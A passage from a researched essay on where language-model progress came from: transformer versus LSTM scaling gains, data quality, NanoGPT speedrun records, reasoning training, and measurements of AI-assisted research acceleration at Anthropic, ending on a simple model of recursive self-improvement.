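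| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simplifies the normalisation | 1.09x |
| Cosine or linear learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05x |

Even these modest figures can't be multiplied together to get the total effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55x loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33x. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in the Model T. As with electric motors and the new factory layout, the losses from removing each part separately overlap.

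In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead added improvements to a plain model. In a model with about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster way of computing attention would have given a combined gain of 3.65x if their effects had multiplied. The measured gain was 3.48x, so the effects hardly overlapped. In a model about twice as large, however, the combined gain was only 1.8x, even though Sanderson and colleagues had classed all three as improvements that help at any scale. They stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run, so longer training might change these figures.

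Gundlach and colleagues then took estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested: 2x for a design called mixture of experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplied by their measured 7.9x, these give about 76x in total, so small models seemed to have gained hundreds of times less than 22,000x.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Part of the gap could disappear if some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and recorded the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute, *C*. Their results approximately follow these curves:

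LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / *C*^0.067

transformer with older components: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / *C*^0.089

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because real text is partly unpredictable. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. Comparing the compute each design needs to reach the same loss gives the transformer's gain, which roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

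| Compute used to train the transformer (FLOP) | Approximate gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6x |
| 10¹⁷ | 30x |
| 10¹⁹ | 130x |
| 10²¹ | 600x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,300x |

The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093, only slightly above 0.089, so the components developed since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every scale.

The last row assumes that developers divided the compute well between a larger model and more training data, which they didn't do at first. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, or roughly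 threefold each for ten times the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from DeepMind's published formula rather than from new training runs. The gain also grows with scale, from about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and nearly 18x at 10²⁴. The correction left the architecture unchanged, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treats it as fixing a single mistake.

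At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper uses as the compute budget for 2023, the total gain comes to about 3,360x:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |

These figures come from the revised paper. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930x in the first version, and people still quote that number widely, partly because it remains in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

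The transformer's log share is therefore 72% here, compared with 20% in Ho and colleagues' analysis. Their equation lowered every transformer's loss by the same proportion, so they measured the transformer's average advantage and attributed most of the growth in that advantage to the general trend.

The revised total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, even though Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, two years earlier. The gap is wider when both are measured from 2012. Halving the compute every eight months from then until 2023 would give more than 90,000x, about 28 times the revised total. Better data, which the revised total leaves out, could account for some of the difference.

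### Large innovations can produce smooth progress

The transformer's growing advantage helps explain why progress in language models looked steady even if one innovation supplied most of it. When the transformer appeared in 2017, researchers were training models with far less compute than they later used. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates its gain at that level of compute as 91x, though even this figure relies on extrapolation. The gain then rose each year as developers used more compute, without any new invention, much as an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly gains a larger lead on larger problems. Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up in progress around the transformer's arrival. They found a pronounced one when they split the data at the start of 2017, but only slight ones when they split it at other dates.

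Growth in compute also explains part of the progress. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together might have given a gain of only about 20x by 2023, less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues expect from ten years of Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, concludes that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs rather than from many incremental innovations. But the larger runs would also have achieved much less with LSTMs, so we can't neatly separate the transformer's contribution from that of the extra compute.

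Compute-equivalent gain may even understate the transformer's contribution. An LSTM must process a passage in order, whereas a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which suits modern chips. That makes very large training runs more practical but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the measure doesn't include this benefit.

### Why the measured rate depends on the reference model

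If an innovation's advantage grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. This kind of model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word, while an ordinary "dense" transformer uses the whole network for every word.

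When compute grows around 3.5-fold a year, the fitted curves imply that the developer's compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over dense transformers stays at 2x. In this example, algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing, which someone who saw only the 63% figure might not expect.

The zero depends on mixture of experts giving the same 2x gain at every scale, which it may not. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, and in both the gain kept rising with compute. The 2.6x for "everything else" appears to include the 2x. Replacing that 2x with 7x would raise the total to about 11,800x and lower the transformer's log share from 72% to 63%. That would make a second change of architecture important, so it would give little support to the view that progress comes mainly from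 small improvements.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Anson Ho notes in a 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, so the figure for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by several orders of magnitude. By that extrapolation, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a well-balanced transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the experiments were far too small to test this. The paper's 2023 budget is also small compared with those of the largest models, which Ho and colleagues put at around 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024.

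Small changes in the exponents make a big difference over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The transformer's log share varies much less, from about 63% to 78% if the other gains stay the same. So the finding that the transformer mattered more than anything else the study examined is much more secure than the 3,360x estimate of the total gain, if the curves keep roughly the same shape at larger scales.

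Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also exaggerate the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, found that LSTMs worked better with one layer than with two, and dropped an older training technique that hurt performance. They still acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, or even change how it grows with scale. A 2025 study, for example, found settings that made the optimiser SGD nearly as good as Adam for training transformers, though researchers had long believed it was much worse.

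But the training passages were only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which may have reduced the transformer's advantage. Transformers can use distant words better than older recurrent networks can.

Results from existing models can't easily replace a larger experiment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from published results, had too few comparable models across different amounts of compute to test whether progress depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Gundlach and colleagues' work as showing "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales. Their experiments were too small to support that word, but the results do count against the usual assumption that an innovation's gain is the same at every scale.

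### Was the transformer one innovation, and could something else have replaced it?

The 352x gain is for a complete transformer over a plain LSTM, and the transformer combined several earlier ideas. Translation systems already used attention, the mechanism that relates distant words to each other, alongside recurrent networks. Layer normalisation dates from 2016, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it gave LSTMs a gain of 1.67x. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the transformer was largely an architectural innovation, because it removed the recurrent part and built the whole network around attention. Counting its ingredients separately would make progress look more gradual, though layer normalisation's 1.67x is only about 9% of the 352x on a logarithmic scale.

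Sanderson and colleagues get a smaller gain from translation results published in 2017. In English-to-German translation, the best earlier system, a group of models that worked together, used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The basic transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of at least 23x. In English-to-French, comparing a larger transformer with a similar group of models gives about 52x. Ho and colleagues cite a gain of 61x over a recurrent translation model from 2014. At similar amounts of compute, Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 90x or more. The earlier models in the translation comparisons weren't all LSTMs, and some were more advanced than a plain LSTM, so one would expect a smaller gain.

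Recurrent networks have also improved since then. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared dense transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that some of them had helped develop. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every amount of compute they tested, xLSTM had the lower loss. One reason is that the compute needed for attention grows with the square of a passage's length, while the compute needed for xLSTM grows in proportion to the length, which leaves more for the rest of the network. The passages were typically 8,192 tokens long, so attention took a relatively large amount of compute.

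This is consistent with the earlier result, because xLSTM differs greatly from the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested. It stores information in a new way, and like a transformer it can process a passage in parallel during training. Its designers could also draw on years of research into transformers. But xLSTM suggests that the 352x figure reflects the gap between transformers and one old design, rather than a permanent limit on recurrent networks. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might eventually have found much of the same gain by another route, as oil refiners did when they devised fluid cracking to get around Houdry's patents. We can't tell how long that would have taken.

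### What small improvements have added

Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), gives a better view of small improvements. It examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The models have about 124 million parameters, similar to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Because the size is fixed, the contest can't detect gains that appear only in larger models.

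The speedrun's methods need roughly 30x less compute than GPT-2-style training did in 2019, an improvement of about 1.6x a year. In a version of the contest with a larger model, the vast majority of records improved on the previous one only modestly. Small improvements can therefore add up to a large one, as Stockfish's patches do. Some of them may be useless elsewhere, though, because contestants optimise for one narrow task. The contest's founder expects that some of the tricks won't work in larger models.

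The speedrun also suggests that the original study missed some improvements. For 2019–2023, which both cover, Gundlach's earlier experiments predict a gain of 2.85x, but the speedrun's average pace implies 6.77x. If innovations missing from the study explain the whole difference, and they work equally well at large scale, the log share of "everything else" rises from 12% to about 20%, and the transformer still accounts for about 65%.

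None of this evidence covers all recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and stopped at innovations from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI tries to include all training. His best guess is that software improvements now cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The estimates he draws on range from around 1.1x to 300x, including their margins of error.

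Ho doubts that architecture alone could explain a rate of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Scale dependence could explain part of the difference, but Ho points out that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An advantage that grows only with compute can't explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is more likely to.

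## How much progress in language models came from data, later training and engineering?

Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should count data as a separate source of progress, alongside compute and algorithms.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He says their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic data (text generated by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from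 2008, but nobody tests for that. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from training models for the skills that people test.

Much of this work consists of many small additions. AI companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge puts the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. But some data techniques are large ideas, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

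Millidge acknowledged that he was relying mostly on experience. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains came from.

### Testing models and data separately

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier picked out as the most useful from a far larger scrape of the web.

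Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven collections with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also trained models at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP to see how performance grew with compute. They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

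At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data improvements had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and the model improvements 3.7x. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on a log scale.

To check whether the gains depended on each other, Patel and Han fitted a simple formula to the 49 scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data.

This explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipe and data. Each combination was trained only once, so the two can't be separated.

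Even if the effects of better data and better models on test scores add up, their compute savings may not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from models gives 44x, but when Patel and Han compared the full 2019 combination directly with the full 2025 one, they found a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate gains apply to the 2019 starting point, data accounts for 92% of the 15x gain on a log scale when data improves first, and 52% when models improve first. Data contributed more in either case, but the two-thirds estimate of its share is less certain than it looks.

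The experiment also used about a millionth as much compute as the largest models of early 2024. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model needs so much text that, with strict filtering, its developers would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

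The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. Most of the later collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so better filtering can't produce gains indefinitely. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or material written by experts.

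Their most important caveat is that many changes to models were valuable because they made larger training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Better normalisation keeps large runs stable, for example, and FlashAttention reduces the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory. A small model may train well without these changes, so small experiments show little benefit from them. Their benefit at larger scale appears in the records as growth in compute.

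The grid also can't show whether the progress came from a few large improvements or many small ones. Each year's recipe or collection combines many decisions, so the 12.0x could have come from one good text-filtering method or from dozens of minor choices.

### What AI companies find

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company often finds small "compute multipliers" of about 1.2x, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while finds a very large one of about 10x. These multipliers are similar to compute-equivalent gains. He guessed that their combined effect was about 4x a year.

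One 10x gain is worth about 13 gains of 1.2x on a log scale. Amodei didn't say how many gains of each size companies find, and the share of progress that comes from large gains depends on those numbers. If a company finds twenty small gains and four medium ones for every large one, the large one accounts for 26% of the progress. If it finds only five small gains and one medium one, the large one accounts for 59%. Both calculations assume that the gains multiply, but tests of the transformer's components suggest that they often don't.

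In February 2026 Steven Byrnes questioned the rate of 4x a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Over seven years, it would make training about 16,000 times as efficient. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes could account for only about 10x from better learning algorithms since 2018. He put the remaining progress into four other categories:

- methods that let models handle much longer passages
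- engineering for particular chips and training set-ups
- better data
- changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as reasoning and the ability to use images

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some of the engineering twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical maximum speed. The company buys ten times as many chips, and communication delays cut their speed to 40% of the maximum. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company can now do ten times as much useful computation. But if it records a 10x increase in compute and a 1.5x improvement in efficiency, it will appear to have gained 15x.

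One reader of the post pointed out that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, so it need not apply to all seven years. Byrnes reworded his argument but doubted that progress had sped up so much, because researchers had easier improvements to find in 2020. Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers include better data, which would make 4x easier to believe. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording refers to algorithms and engineering.

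A third reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. The reader also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and saw no obvious reason for this in the published methods. Byrnes replied that data could be the reason, because Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Without an experiment like Patel and Han's, outsiders can't tell whether such a gain comes from a secret algorithm or better data.

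That reader also reported that chips in published training runs from 2019 to 2025 reached between 30% and 55% of their maximum speed, with no large improvement over time. The earliest figure came from a single chip and the latest from 32,000 chips working together. Engineers had to make many improvements just to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew, and measures of algorithmic progress don't include any of them.

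### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Both disputes are about how to divide credit for progress, and a small project called nanochat offers a specific example. In a January 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), its creator, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reported that nanochat could outperform GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, at a cost of about $73. He said OpenAI's original training run in 2019 took a week on 32 chips and cost about $43,000. The cost had therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years. The table shows a way Byrnes suggested to split this reduction into parts, and adds each part's share on a log scale.

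| Source of the saving | Improvement | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Engineering | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

None of the four categories dominates, but Byrnes only meant to show that his account could be consistent with the total. The hardware figure comes from a separate estimate that computing power per dollar rises by about 30% a year, while the other three are guesses that happen to multiply to the right number.

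Later changes to nanochat provide some direct evidence about data. In February 2026, two improvements to the model and its training cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, a speedup of 1.10x. In March, switching to a different dataset cut it to 2.02 hours, a further speedup of 1.37x. The change of dataset helped more than the two earlier changes combined, although building that dataset presumably involved many choices.

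### The nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun, the contest to train a small model quickly, offers a much longer record of individual changes. Its rules forbid changing the training text, so better data can't explain the gains. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists each record and what changed. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes in January 2025. Most of that gain came from learning more from each token, which cut the number of tokens needed from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

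By 2026 human contestants had reached 79.7 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an automated research system then cut this to 77.5 seconds in June, which makes the total speed-up about 35x. The table shows each record's contribution, calculated from the published times.

| Record | Main change | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (October 2024) | Four adjustments to the network, including its starting values | 1.47x | 11% |
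| 2 (June 2024) | Better learning rate and rotary encoding | 1.43x | 10% |
| 12 (November 2024) | FlexAttention, which handles long passages efficiently | 1.43x | 10% |
| 9 (November 2024) | New connections between layers and two other changes | 1.32x | 8% |
| 3 (October 2024) | The Muon optimiser | 1.26x | 7% |
| 15 other records up to January 2025 | Various | 1.02x to 1.16x each | 32% |
| All later records up to June 2026 | Various | about 2.3x together | 23% |

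The five largest records supply about 45% of the total gain, but three of them combined several changes. The later steps are much smaller. More than 60 records since January 2025 have averaged little more than 1% each. (The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, which added about 4 seconds, so the table slightly understates later progress.)

The small steps came unevenly. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a later copy of the list, shows no new records between late January and late May 2025, and then two that together saved about 2 seconds. That autumn, the record time fell by about 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the drop to 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and 4 seconds. Ten changed the model or how it learns, and six were engineering.

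METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by how much expertise they took and how original their ideas were. Together, these records gave a 31x speed-up. Changes that took little or moderate expertise gave 21x, or 89% of the total on a log scale, because the speed-ups multiply. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x.

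An unoriginal change can still be large. Adopting FlexAttention mostly meant switching to a new software library, yet it gave a larger speed-up than Muon, which METR calls a breakthrough. Borrowed ideas also depend on research others did before the speedrun. Muon may be more valuable than its speedrun result suggests, because developers later used it to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

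Most of the contest's gains carried over to somewhat larger models. In January 2025 Jordan used the contest's methods to train a model with 350 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the contest's small model. Training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12x speed-up, compared with 15x for the small model. An earlier version of the methods had made the small model about 3.5 times as fast to train, and it cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 2.5.

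The list of records leaves out failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas to bring the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. Most of the failures replaced some part of the existing method with a newer one. Contestants had been tuning the existing parts for months, so an untuned replacement nearly always did worse, even if it might have been better after similar tuning. In terms of the NK model, the method was close to a local peak.

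The idea that worked added a step to the model. Part of each attention layer's output repeats information the network already has about the current word, so the students subtracted that part. Their first version subtracted all of it in three layers, and the model narrowly missed the target loss. They then used training to set how much to subtract in each part of six layers, which took 36 new adjustable numbers and about 15 lines of code. djdumpling explains that an addition only has to improve the model, not outperform a carefully tuned component as a replacement must.

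### Reasoning models and training environments

Nanochat's comparison with GPT-2 and the speedrun both concern basic language ability, so they miss the largest recent change in post-training, which is the use of reinforcement learning to create reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of one such model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. During the reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes successful ways of reasoning more likely.

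Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more pre-training compute. That would put reasoning among the rare, very large multipliers on Amodei's scale. Amodei treats it as a change of paradigm because it gave developers a second kind of training to scale up. The 10x estimate applies to tests that reward careful reasoning, and it excludes the extra compute these models use to answer each question. Post-training has produced other large gains. An earlier study that Epoch lists estimated most individual improvements at 5x to 30x.

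The reasoning gain also depended on earlier progress. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, and Millidge argues that it began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. Epoch's review suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Steady improvement in pre-training therefore brought models to the point where reasoning training could work, much as steady improvement in aircraft eventually made a non-stop Atlantic crossing possible.

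In this case, a large innovation didn't give its inventor a long lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview. Amodei thought R1 had probably been very cheap to make, given that DeepSeek already had a strong pre-trained model. He expected the advantage to shift back to companies with more computing power as reinforcement learning became more expensive.

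Developers now train models in many environments. An environment is a set of tasks, with tools for attempting them and a way to check the results. Some closely copy websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, and others imitate a programmer's computer. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, according to Epoch's review.

Whether this counts as one large idea or many small additions depends partly on how well the skills transfer. Progress would require thousands of environments if each improved performance only on its own tasks, but most of the credit would belong to the general method if a few environments improved performance on nearly everything. The evidence falls between these cases. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that the training greatly improved performance in mathematics, competitive programming and similar reasoning. Epoch's review finds that models generalise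 beyond their benchmarks to some extent, but does not establish how much.

Millidge compares the environments to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. He thinks the need for so many examples is a sign that models still lack an essential part of general learning ability. Even on his account, though, the environments depend on the method. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that in reinforcement learning the data would have been useless without the algorithm, so nobody can say which caused more of the progress.

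The same problem arose with electric motors and factory layouts. Two developers can end up with the same system, trained with reinforcement learning in a thousand environments, but see different gains from the last step. The gain will usually be small if that step was adding the thousandth environment, and could be very large if it was adding reinforcement learning.

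## What changes when AI systems do the research themselves?

Much of the progress in the nanoGPT speedrun came from people who tried an idea, timed the result and kept it if it helped. AI systems can now do a lot of this work. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that these systems could therefore speed up AI progress even if they never have great ideas of their own. Favaro and Clark accept that a few innovations, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, changed the field, but they note that such ideas come years apart. The rest of the time, developers train a larger model, find out what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. If AI can do most of that, each better model shortens the work on the next one.

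Automating enough AI research would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point and might never do so, but it reports several internal measurements that suggest movement toward it.

| Measurement | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer merges per day | 8x the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Counts lines, not quality, so it almost certainly overstates the gain |
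| Output with AI compared with no AI, as 130 research staff estimated it | About 4x (median, March 2026) | Developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speed-up when Claude optimises code that trains a small model | 3x in May 2025, 52x in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| How often Claude picks a better next step than the researcher did | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |

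Claude is far ahead of people at speeding up the training code, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. The last row is much less impressive than it looks, because when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The claim that most progress is incremental can also mean either that researchers spend most of their time on small improvements or that small improvements produce most of the gain. Researchers may spend nearly all their time on small improvements while a rare innovation produces most of the gain, as the transformer appears to have done. Anthropic's argument depends on small improvements producing enough of the gain that making them much faster matters, even if they don't produce most of it.

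Anthropic also expects the remaining human work to limit the speed-up, which is an application of Amdahl's law from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of that 80% would only make it 5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit: once Claude was writing most of the code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck.

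### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff from the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

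METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

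METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

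In informal polls, employees estimated a much larger effect, with Anthropic's latest model letting them work up to 12 times as fast. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. By Amdahl's law, a 12x speed-up on 55% of the work would roughly double the overall pace.

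In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implied. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. METR says that much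 of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Did automation cause the speed-up?

One large innovation could also explain the same chart. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from reasoning models, if the company took longer to get large-scale reasoning training working.

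Epoch AI has found a similar pattern across developers. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability. A separate trend line for reasoning models described the change best, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for a year. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, which weakens this argument. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

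That account is possible, but one cause would have to fade about as fast as another took over. If AI assistance were the main cause throughout, the pace should have kept rising as the assistants improved, but a single steeper line fits the public scores reasonably well. There are too few models to tell which explanation is right. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would favour automation, but the underlying figures aren't public.

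There is fairly good evidence that the pace at Anthropic increased, but much weaker public evidence that automation caused most of the increase. If reasoning training was the main cause, then a large innovation sped up progress for at least a year.

### When faster research feeds on itself

AI assistance can double the pace of research once without starting a runaway process. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Economists and AI forecasters describe this with a simple model.

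Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when *E* doubles once, so *A* is proportional to *E*^*r*. Doubling *A* means multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*). When *r* is 1.2, that is a factor of 1.78, so each doubling of *A* takes 1.78 times as much new effort as the one before.

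Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

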